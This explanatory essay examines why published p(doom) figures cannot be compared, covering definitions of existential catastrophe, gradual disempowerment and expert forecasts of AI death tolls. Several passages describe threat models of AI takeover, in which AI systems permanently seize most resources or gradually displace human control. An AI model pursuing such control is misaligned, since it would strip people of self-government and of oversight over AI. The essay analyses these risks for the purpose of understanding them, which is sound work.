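# Separating AI doom estimates by outcome, time horizon and severity

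## Why stated p(doom) figures cannot be compared

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to lead to a disastrous outcome. People give it as a percentage, so someone with "a p(doom) of 20%" thinks there is a one-in-five chance of some kind of disaster. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* defines doom as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many speakers mean something narrower or broader, and few say which.

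A p(doom) figure is a subjective degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Two people can still compare hunches about the same event, but most published p(doom) figures refer to different events.

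*How to define p(doom) and why it matters* shows that a p(doom) figure can be exact while the event it refers to stays vague. Degrees of belief are usually measured by the bets a person would accept, but this fails for extinction because nobody could collect the winnings. The post instead imagines a genie who offers to settle the world's fate by spinning a wheel that lands on "lose" with probability p. A person who would accept the spin at 10% but refuse it at any higher chance of losing has a p(doom) of 10%. This defines the number but not what counts as losing. A commenter objected that Elon Musk regards permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control over their collective future for good, as a good outcome. If so, Musk would not count it as losing, though others would.

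### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and in risks from AI. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). His examples were predictions about the end of the world in general, from the Doomsday Clock, Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke in its early years. It became widely used in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior researchers, including Hinton, began to warn in public. By that December, the New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" (quoted in Shendruk).

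The term p(doom) reached the general public in September 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Their colleague Samuel Marks added that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three posts the next day. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In October the economist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

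The three posts appeared within hours of one another, but their claims differ. Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. Axios opened its report with the warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's wording but not Hubinger's. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Marks also widened the outcome. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes the parenthesis covers.

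The same estimate has been reported as the probability of different outcomes. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) read the entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a public list of estimates as a 10–25% probability of "something bad happening". Four days later, Shendruk printed the same 10–25% in a table and defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction.

### Six listed figures and the statements behind them

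The public list has entries for about forty people, ranging from 0%, for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.999999%, the top of the range for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Footnotes record what some of the speakers assumed, but people who copy the numbers often leave the footnotes out. The table below compares six entries with what the speakers said.

| Speaker | Listed figure | Outcome | Time window | Condition |
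|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | >10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | None stated |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | about 10–20% | "Annihilation" of humanity | 5 to 10 years from March 2025 | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | "Turns out catastrophic" | None for the catastrophe itself | None stated |
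| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute | 50% | Not given on the list | Not given on the list | Someone builds artificial superintelligence |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | about 5–50% | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Developers build the AI badly |

Unlike Amodei's estimate, Musk's has a timeframe, but only because a senator asked for one. In the exchange reproduced in ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, Ted Cruz asked how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%". Cruz then asked about the timeframe, and Musk said 5 to 10 years.

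At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he began with "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without mentioning extinction or a date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the phrase as covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. The list dates Amodei's 10–25% range to the day of this interview, although he gave a single number there. The range had already appeared that June in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Amodei's name is therefore attached to a range from one source, a date from another and a definition he did not give.

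Bengio's 20% comes from a July 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, in which he gave some of the reasoning behind it. He put the probability of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade at 50%, and the probability that AI, or humans themselves, would turn the technology against humanity at scale at more than 50%. The product of these is more than 25%, so he must have also considered something that lowered the estimate, perhaps the chance that such an attack falls short of catastrophe. His figure also includes people using AI as a weapon, which an estimate covering only out-of-control AI systems would exclude.

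The entry for Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is dated May 2025, but that is when an editor of the list looked up the source, an email interview from 2011. The interviewer had asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions, and that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year version, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. On the list, this tentative answer from 2011 looks like a recent confidence interval.

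Irving's 50% estimate, from October 2026, applies only if someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It doesn't cover how likely that is or how soon it might happen, so a person could share the estimate while thinking that superintelligence will never exist.

At least one entry is hardly an estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%, a range drawn from a 2022 essay. In it, Karnofsky expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon. The range therefore shows which views Karnofsky found overconfident. It also concerns AI takeover, which means that AI systems that do not share human aims gain control of the world, whether or not people die.

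### What the speakers leave out

To compare two of these figures, a reader needs to know four things about each.

One reason stated p(doom) figures cannot be compared is that they may refer to different outcomes, such as extinction, AI takeover or the collapse of civilisation. A person can think one of these likely and another unlikely.

Even estimates that name the same outcome may differ in how severe it must be to count. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Somebody who says "catastrophe" could mean either. Some people think AI might kill almost everyone and still report a p(doom) near zero, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive.

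The estimates also cover different time windows. Axios reports Hinton's 10–20% without a date, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports it as the chance of extinction "within the next three decades". The podcaster Lex Fridman is on the list at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, but he apparently means the probability that AI kills everyone at any point in the future, which is a much milder view than a 10% risk by 2036.

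The last is what the speaker assumes. Irving assumes superintelligence, while Hubinger does not. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems able to improve themselves, so the 10% must include the chance that such systems do not arrive within ten years. Speakers also differ in what they expect people to do about the danger. One entry on the list, below 1% for extinction by 2100, is based on the belief that humanity will always find ways to intervene. Speakers also differ in how far they defer to others. Hinton has given more than 50% as a personal impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account, which readers could easily mistake for a change of mind.

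In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people worried about AI should drop the term because of this kind of ambiguity. King's examples of what it could mean include the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across the board) or after superintelligence. These probabilities could differ widely and, more importantly, so could the facts that would change a person's mind about them. Whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can become AGI matters a great deal to the short-term estimate. It doesn't matter to an estimate that assumes superintelligence, which depends much more on the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend).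 Two people who don't say which probability they mean can each offer good evidence and still be arguing about different things.

A reader's comment under King's post gives an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning permanent disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Alice concludes that they disagree about what will happen, when they nearly agree about that. They actually disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, which neither has mentioned.

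Rough p(doom) figures can show large disagreements when people have the same event in mind. Defenders of the term argue that someone at 0.1% and someone at 90% must disagree about something large, and that a conversation about policy goes better once both know this. In a long conversation, they can check that they mean the same event. Nobody has checked this across a list of forty names, so someone who counts only extinction as doom and expects a few thousand survivors is listed near zero, beside people who expect no disaster at all.

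King also objected to p(doom) as rhetoric, because it has become a sign of membership among people who worry about AI and opponents can easily dismiss it as a made-up number. King advises naming the exact class of future events when talking to someone comfortable with probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) names the event in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, stating at the outset that "x-risk" in the essay means only extinction by AI.

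The word "doom" can also mislead because, in ordinary English, it suggests a fate that nobody can escape. A p(doom) of 20% can therefore sound like a 20% chance that humanity is already beyond saving. As *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, the term refers only to whether the catastrophe happens. Someone can have a p(doom) of 20% and still think that governments could remove nearly all of that risk, so they would put the chance that catastrophe is inevitable close to zero.

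### Some basic probability

Harford reports figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. These systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The two figures are consistent because each is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time up to the given date. A cumulative probability can only rise or stay level as the date moves later, since the longer period includes the shorter one.

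A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another happens. A comment on King's post proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that if it does, extinction within those ten years has a 50% chance. Leaving aside other routes to extinction by AI, the overall probability is

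0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

This person answers 10% to Hubinger's question, but 50% when asked about extinction on Irving's condition with the same ten-year limit. On a list, the two answers would look like a fivefold disagreement.

Events can also be nested or overlap. One event is nested in another when it cannot happen without the other. Extinction is nested in existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Two events overlap when they can happen together or apart, as AI takeover and extinction can. If each has a probability of 20%, and the chance of both is 10%, the chance of at least one is 20% + 20% − 10% = 30%. Simply adding the two figures would count the shared cases twice.

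TechRadar reports that Amodei paired the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. They sum to 100%, which, taken literally, leaves no probability for a middling outcome.

Reports of survey results usually give the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, because the one very high answer raises the mean without changing the median. AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment show a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

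## What counts as doom: extinction, disempowerment and lost potential

The broadest outcome that people call doom comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which nobody dies but humanity can never recover. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that held power for a decade, would be horrible, but Bostrom classes both as "endurable" because humanity could eventually rebuild.

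Strictly speaking, an existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that people also use the term for the catastrophe itself, and often for extinction alone. Someone who puts "x-risk" at 5% may therefore mean the chance that everyone dies, or the chance of any outcome on Bostrom's much longer list.

### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three kinds

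Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes:

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth.
- In a crunch, people survive but never develop into "posthumans", beings with abilities far beyond ours. A world government that halts technological progress for good would be one cause.
- In a shriek, posthumans do arise, but their world contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
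- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

Bostrom uses a badly designed superintelligence as an example in two of these classes. In his example of a bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In his example of a shriek, it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it, but some form of posthuman life goes on. The probability that an AI takeover would end in extinction therefore has to be estimated separately.

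Whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends on what we consider desirable. In Bostrom's example, if a desirable future must include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then.

Bostrom also thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes and every cause, from nanotechnology to asteroids, with no deadline, while Hubinger's 10% covers one outcome from one cause over ten years.

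Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the scheme around "technological maturity", meaning nearly the greatest control over nature that any civilisation could achieve. Humanity can go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive and never reach it (permanent stagnation). It can also reach maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them (subsequent ruination). Bostrom notes that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while the other two require a value judgement. People who expect exactly the same future could therefore disagree about whether it is a flawed realisation.

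The philosopher Toby Ord uses a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Talking to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord illustrated collapse with a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

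Some of Ord's dystopias would not look like disasters to the people in them. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord describes a world that deliberately replaces people with machines, without realising that the machines cannot feel anything. Freezing civilisation at its present level would also count as a dystopia if its potential is much greater than what it has achieved. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may have settled the rest of its life.

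Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for existential catastrophe vague, saying only that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone, with very little left. Convergence Analysis would define it as the loss of "the vast majority" of that potential and use another name for smaller permanent losses. Under that definition, a future in which humanity achieves half its potential would not be an existential catastrophe, though the loss might be larger than any in history.

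### Greaves's candidate definitions

Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines "potential" precisely. Greaves (2023) examined the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and found a problem with each.

The simplest candidate definition is human extinction. But humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also has to allow for successors, since humans evolving into another species, or giving way to beings just as intelligent and sentient, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which is precise but leaves out permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse.

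A second approach counts any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On this definition, nobody can be certain that a catastrophe has happened, since even the most secure-looking dictatorship might fall. The definition can also make a trivial act an existential catastrophe. For example, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who is born later, which could lead to a permanent tyranny a century on. Greaves finds this a little strange but not a reason to reject the definition, because nobody could have foreseen the consequence and so nobody would waste effort trying to prevent it.

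The third approach replaces actual value with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)],

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate painless extinction and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Nothing in the concept itself settles which to use.

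Greaves uses a case called Secret lock-in to show a problem with the words "given C". A dictatorship takes over the world, and AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it. If people later discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, so on the ordinary reading of "given C" the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the discovery only revealed it. Greaves therefore prefers a reading that considers only what C would cause. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so on this reading the discovery isn't a catastrophe. One could instead use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows, but one would then have to specify which science's chances are relevant.

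Last comes potential, in Bostrom's and Ord's sense. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects with another dictatorship, one that has a 1% chance of falling. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0. The best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all. Expected value, by contrast, falls to

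0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

If potential stood near 100 before, about 94% of it has been lost. Potential might also mean how well things would go if humanity acted in the best possible way from now on. That reading excludes many of the scenarios people worry about, which are bad because humanity is not expected to act well. Greaves concludes that the only workable reading of potential is equivalent to expected value.

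Greaves ends up counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large part of humanity's expected value. The word "permanently" excludes a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates a vast number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal.

The expected-value definition fits p(doom) awkwardly because it makes doom depend on what a person already expects. Greaves observes that an outcome that is already almost certain is close to the status quo, so its arrival removes little expected value. With the same illustrative values, and a permanent loss of control worth 5, an optimist who gives that outcome a 5% chance and a good future 95% starts with an expected value of 95.25. If control is lost, the optimist loses about 95% of it. A pessimist with the odds reversed starts at 9.75 and loses only about 49%. At either of Greaves's suggested thresholds,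 losing control would be an existential catastrophe for the optimist but not for the pessimist, who thinks it far more likely. People who state a p(doom) usually compare the outcome with a good future instead, whatever they expect to happen.

### Three hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on three futures that often come up in arguments about AI.

| Definition of doom | Humans keep the Solar System, AIs take the rest | Everyone dies, conscious successors flourish | People live well but control nothing |
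|---|---|---|---|
| No humans remain alive | No | Yes | No |
| Premature end of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No | No | No |
| Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Yes, unless the AIs' own future is valuable | No | Yes, unless whoever is in control creates a valuable future |
| Lost expected value (Greaves) | Yes, if the future is now worth far less than expected | No | Yes, if the future is now worth far less than expected |
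| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | No, because no humans survive | Yes |

If humanity kept only the Solar System, it would have a minute share of what Bostrom thinks is available. If Earth supported a billion people for another billion years, they would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years, so a future confined to Earth would achieve one part in 10¹⁶ of that total. The whole Solar System has more room than Earth, but not enough to change the comparison much.

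Bostrom's definition, however, refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes AIs built by people. Little would be lost if they filled the other galaxies with happy, conscious beings, but nearly everything would be lost if they filled them with machinery that nobody values. Some people argue that AIs willing to spare a whole solar system for humans must share some human values, and would probably do something worthwhile elsewhere too. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a future of this general kind as likely, arguing that AIs that cared even slightly about human welfare could give people a high quality of life with few resources and keep almost everything else.

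Under most of the philosophers' definitions, it would not be doom if everyone died but conscious successors flourished, though most people would call it that. Ord includes any new kind of moral agent in "humanity", in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. If the successors were unconscious, Bostrom would call the future a flawed realisation, because it would be rich and capable but nobody would be there to benefit. Greaves adds that even unconscious AI successors need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

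The rule that extinction can never be more likely than existential catastrophe has an exception. Someone who thinks worthy successors could make up for the loss of humanity could consistently give extinction a 30% probability and existential catastrophe 20%. The eight billion deaths would still be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but these definitions don't depend on the number of deaths.

In the third case, people live comfortably but have no say over anything important. How bad this is depends on why control matters. If it matters only as a way to secure good outcomes, people lose little when AIs produce those outcomes anyway. But if governing themselves is part of what makes their future worth having, they lose a lot even if everyone is comfortable. Someone who uses the term "permanent disempowerment" for this loss of control hasn't said which view they hold.

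### Sudden and gradual disempowerment

People could lose control quickly or slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that most scenarios of AI risk involve a sudden loss of control, after AI capabilities jump or AI systems act together against people. In the gradual scenario, companies, governments and consumers hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until human choices no longer have much effect on the economy, the culture or the state. This could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone.

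Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because people have some direct influence, through voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work. They think this need matters more than people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would be more like an oil state, which can neglect its citizens without losing much revenue. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and an automated force would remove that check.

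Remedies in one area can weaken people's position in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI profits. People can still buy what they need, but they rely on the state for income when it no longer needs their work or taxes. Companies that profit from automation would also have money to spend on shaping policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and this could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues also consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall below today's,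 because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends.

Much depends on whether the process is irreversible. Relative disempowerment would leave people comfortable, organised and free to complain for some time, and it isn't obvious that they would fail to act. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't. Such competition makes resistance harder, but it doesn't show that the major powers would fail to agree on limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A probability of gradual disempowerment therefore has to include the chance that progress continues.

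The slow scenario causes two problems for anyone stating a p(doom). First, it may not count as an AI takeover, since no AI seizes anything, so a person could give takeover 5% and permanent disempowerment 40% without contradiction. Survey respondents may also imagine either a coup or a slow decline when they read "disempowerment". Second, the slow scenario has no obvious date. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return, so if people lost the ability to recover control in 2035 and died out in 2150, the existential catastrophe would fall in 2035. In a gradual process, though, people might not be able to tell when that point had passed.

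### How a 20% p(doom) fits with a 95% chance of existential catastrophe

Suppose someone expects the following:

- extinction: 20%
- humans survive and live well, but AIs permanently control nearly all resources: 75%
- humans keep control of their future: 5%

If "doom" means extinction, this person's p(doom) is 20%. If the AIs' own future has little value, this person's probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense is 20% + 75% = 95%. Some members of the rationalist community have used this example to argue that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. At least one participant in these debates holds similar estimates, putting extinction at 10–30% and extinction or permanent disempowerment together at 90–95%.

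A low p(doom) can make the speaker sound optimistic. Listeners who hear 20% tend to assume that the other 80% is good, when it may consist almost entirely of futures in which AIs own everything. The speaker can defend only the claim that extinction is unlikely while getting credit for the much bolder claim that humanity will probably keep its potential. Ben Mann of Anthropic, for example, said in a podcast interview that his "x-risk" was 0–10%. That is a fairly common view if he meant extinction, but if he meant existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, he was giving at least a 90% chance that humanity avoids every drastic and permanent loss, including permanent disempowerment on a cosmic scale.

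Critics reply that ordinary usage has moved away from Bostrom's. People who call a war "existential" for a country mean that the country might cease to exist, and a government that used the word for slower future growth would seem dishonest. Most people also judge the future against what they have now, so failing to acquire other galaxies seems to them nothing like being killed. On this view, Bostrom was wrong to put extinction and lost potential under one heading, and people who now say "x-risk" to mean extinction are using the word sensibly.

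Defenders of the original meaning answer that "extinction" already means everyone dying, and that people need a term for the permanent loss of nearly everything humanity could have achieved. They also object to letting the meaning of "doom" depend on a person's forecast. Someone who thinks AIs would never spare a powerless humanity can treat extinction and disempowerment as practically the same, but they still have to talk to people who expect humanity to survive without power. The critics are probably right about how most people now use the word, so Bostrom's definition is a poor guide to what a speaker means, and there is good reason to ask which outcomes they include.

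The threshold also matters. By Bostrom's numbers, a future that achieved only 1% of what biological humans could do in the reachable universe would still contain 10³² years of life, a hundred trillion times as many as a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. Some people don't consider that a catastrophe and would require a loss of more than 99.999%. Others suggest measuring the future against recent history and counting it as a failure only if its total value stays below some multiple of the value of the happiest lives today.

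The threshold would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, an assumption that the research organisation Forethought calls "Dichotomy". If futures are spread across the whole range, a small change in the threshold can move a lot of probability into or out of "doom". Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that Dichotomy lies behind Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects that rule, arguing that people can also change the long-term future in other ways. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, rather than combining them in one number.

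### Lost potential and the ethics of future people

How bad it would be never to settle other galaxies depends on how much weight one gives to people who would exist only if we did. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Extinction and confinement to Earth are then almost equally bad, because on Bostrom's figures confinement would preserve only one part in 10¹⁶ of the potential value. On views that treat failing to create a happy person as much less serious than killing one, extinction by AI is far worse, because it would kill about eight billion people and comfortable confinement would kill nobody.

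Critics of p(doom) add that two people might both say 20% while one imagines AIs taking human bodies apart for their atoms and the other imagines humans slowly losing influence while everyone lives well. Preventing these outcomes would take different measures. Someone who rejects the total view might reasonably care more about preventing a permanent dictatorship or vast suffering than about how many happy people eventually exist.

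People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad premature extinction is on "person-affecting" theories, where the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people. Premature extinction is also less likely to count as bad on theories that give strong priority to reducing suffering. A few writers think extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals. People with these views may still want a word for disasters such as a permanent global tyranny, but they couldn't use Greaves's definition, which compares how bad a disaster is with how bad extinction would be.

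Lost potential can matter even without the total view. Bostrom points out that with mature technology, people might live indefinitely, perhaps as software, and that how much life each could have would depend on the physical resources they controlled. Losing most of the universe would then reduce how much life existing people could have. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project that deserves loyalty, regardless of total welfare. But neither argument implies that losing distant galaxies is nearly as bad as everyone dying.

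In an informal online poll in the effective altruism community, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, which suggests that people who worry about AI often leave it out. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has adopted many of Bostrom's ideas. Respondents chose the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The options ranged from vast suffering and extinction, through a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, to AIs taking control without bloodshed while human welfare rises.

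The median answer for the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life if someone builds AGI was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. Someone who gave both answers would have a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether disempowerment counts as doom.

The poll is too small to show how common either definition is. Its 21 respondents were volunteers, probably including a few who came from LessWrong. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 80% would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 60% to 90% of the community. Only 12 people answered the question about mass loss of life, and between five and seven answered the one about disempowerment. The organiser also decided which scenarios were milder, and one participant objected that several of them could never last, because AIs in control would soon kill people who had become useless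 to them.

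## Severity measured in deaths

Forecasting groups usually ask about a death toll because deaths are easier to count than "doom", and a forecast of doom can't be scored until people agree on what the word means. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on long-term risks, once wanted to base a question on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Its staff struggled to find a fair test for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential, so they settled for asking about extinction and collapse.

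Death tolls are nested events, since a disaster that kills 800 million people also kills a million. Raising the toll can therefore lower a person's probability or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. If D is the number of people AI kills before some date, and b is a larger toll than a, then

P(D ≥ b) ≤ P(D ≥ a).

If someone gives probabilities for at least two different death tolls, the difference between them is the chance of a toll that reaches the lower number but not the higher one. Someone who gives 10% to at least a million deaths and 2% to at least 800 million is giving 8% to a toll of at least a million but fewer than 800 million. This only applies when both probabilities come from the same person and cover the same causes and period.

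Four thresholds recur in forecasts about AI. The lowest is an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The next is a million deaths in a single year. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, counts four pandemics that deadly in the past century, including COVID-19, but the war in Ukraine had not killed a million people in any year by 2024. A global catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The highest threshold is usually called extinction, though it also covers outcomes in which fewer than 5,000 people survive.

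### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked about both the lowest threshold and the 10% one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. About 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and some 1,400 members of the American public answer alongside them. The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

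According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies a probability of roughly 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.50). Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

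The event behind the 62% could therefore be a single transport accident, or a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. The damage threshold can matter as much as the death threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on a public forecasting website, required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025 the median of its 135 forecasters was 75%. LEAP's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031 on a question that required 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The higher damage threshold probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups may also disagree about AI.

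For the 10% threshold, Wave 9 included questions about two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe in each scenario. It also gives the figures for no stated scenario, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

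| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | Not given |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe is five times as likely by 2050 or 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If so, a high probability of small disasters helps lower the probability of enormous ones.

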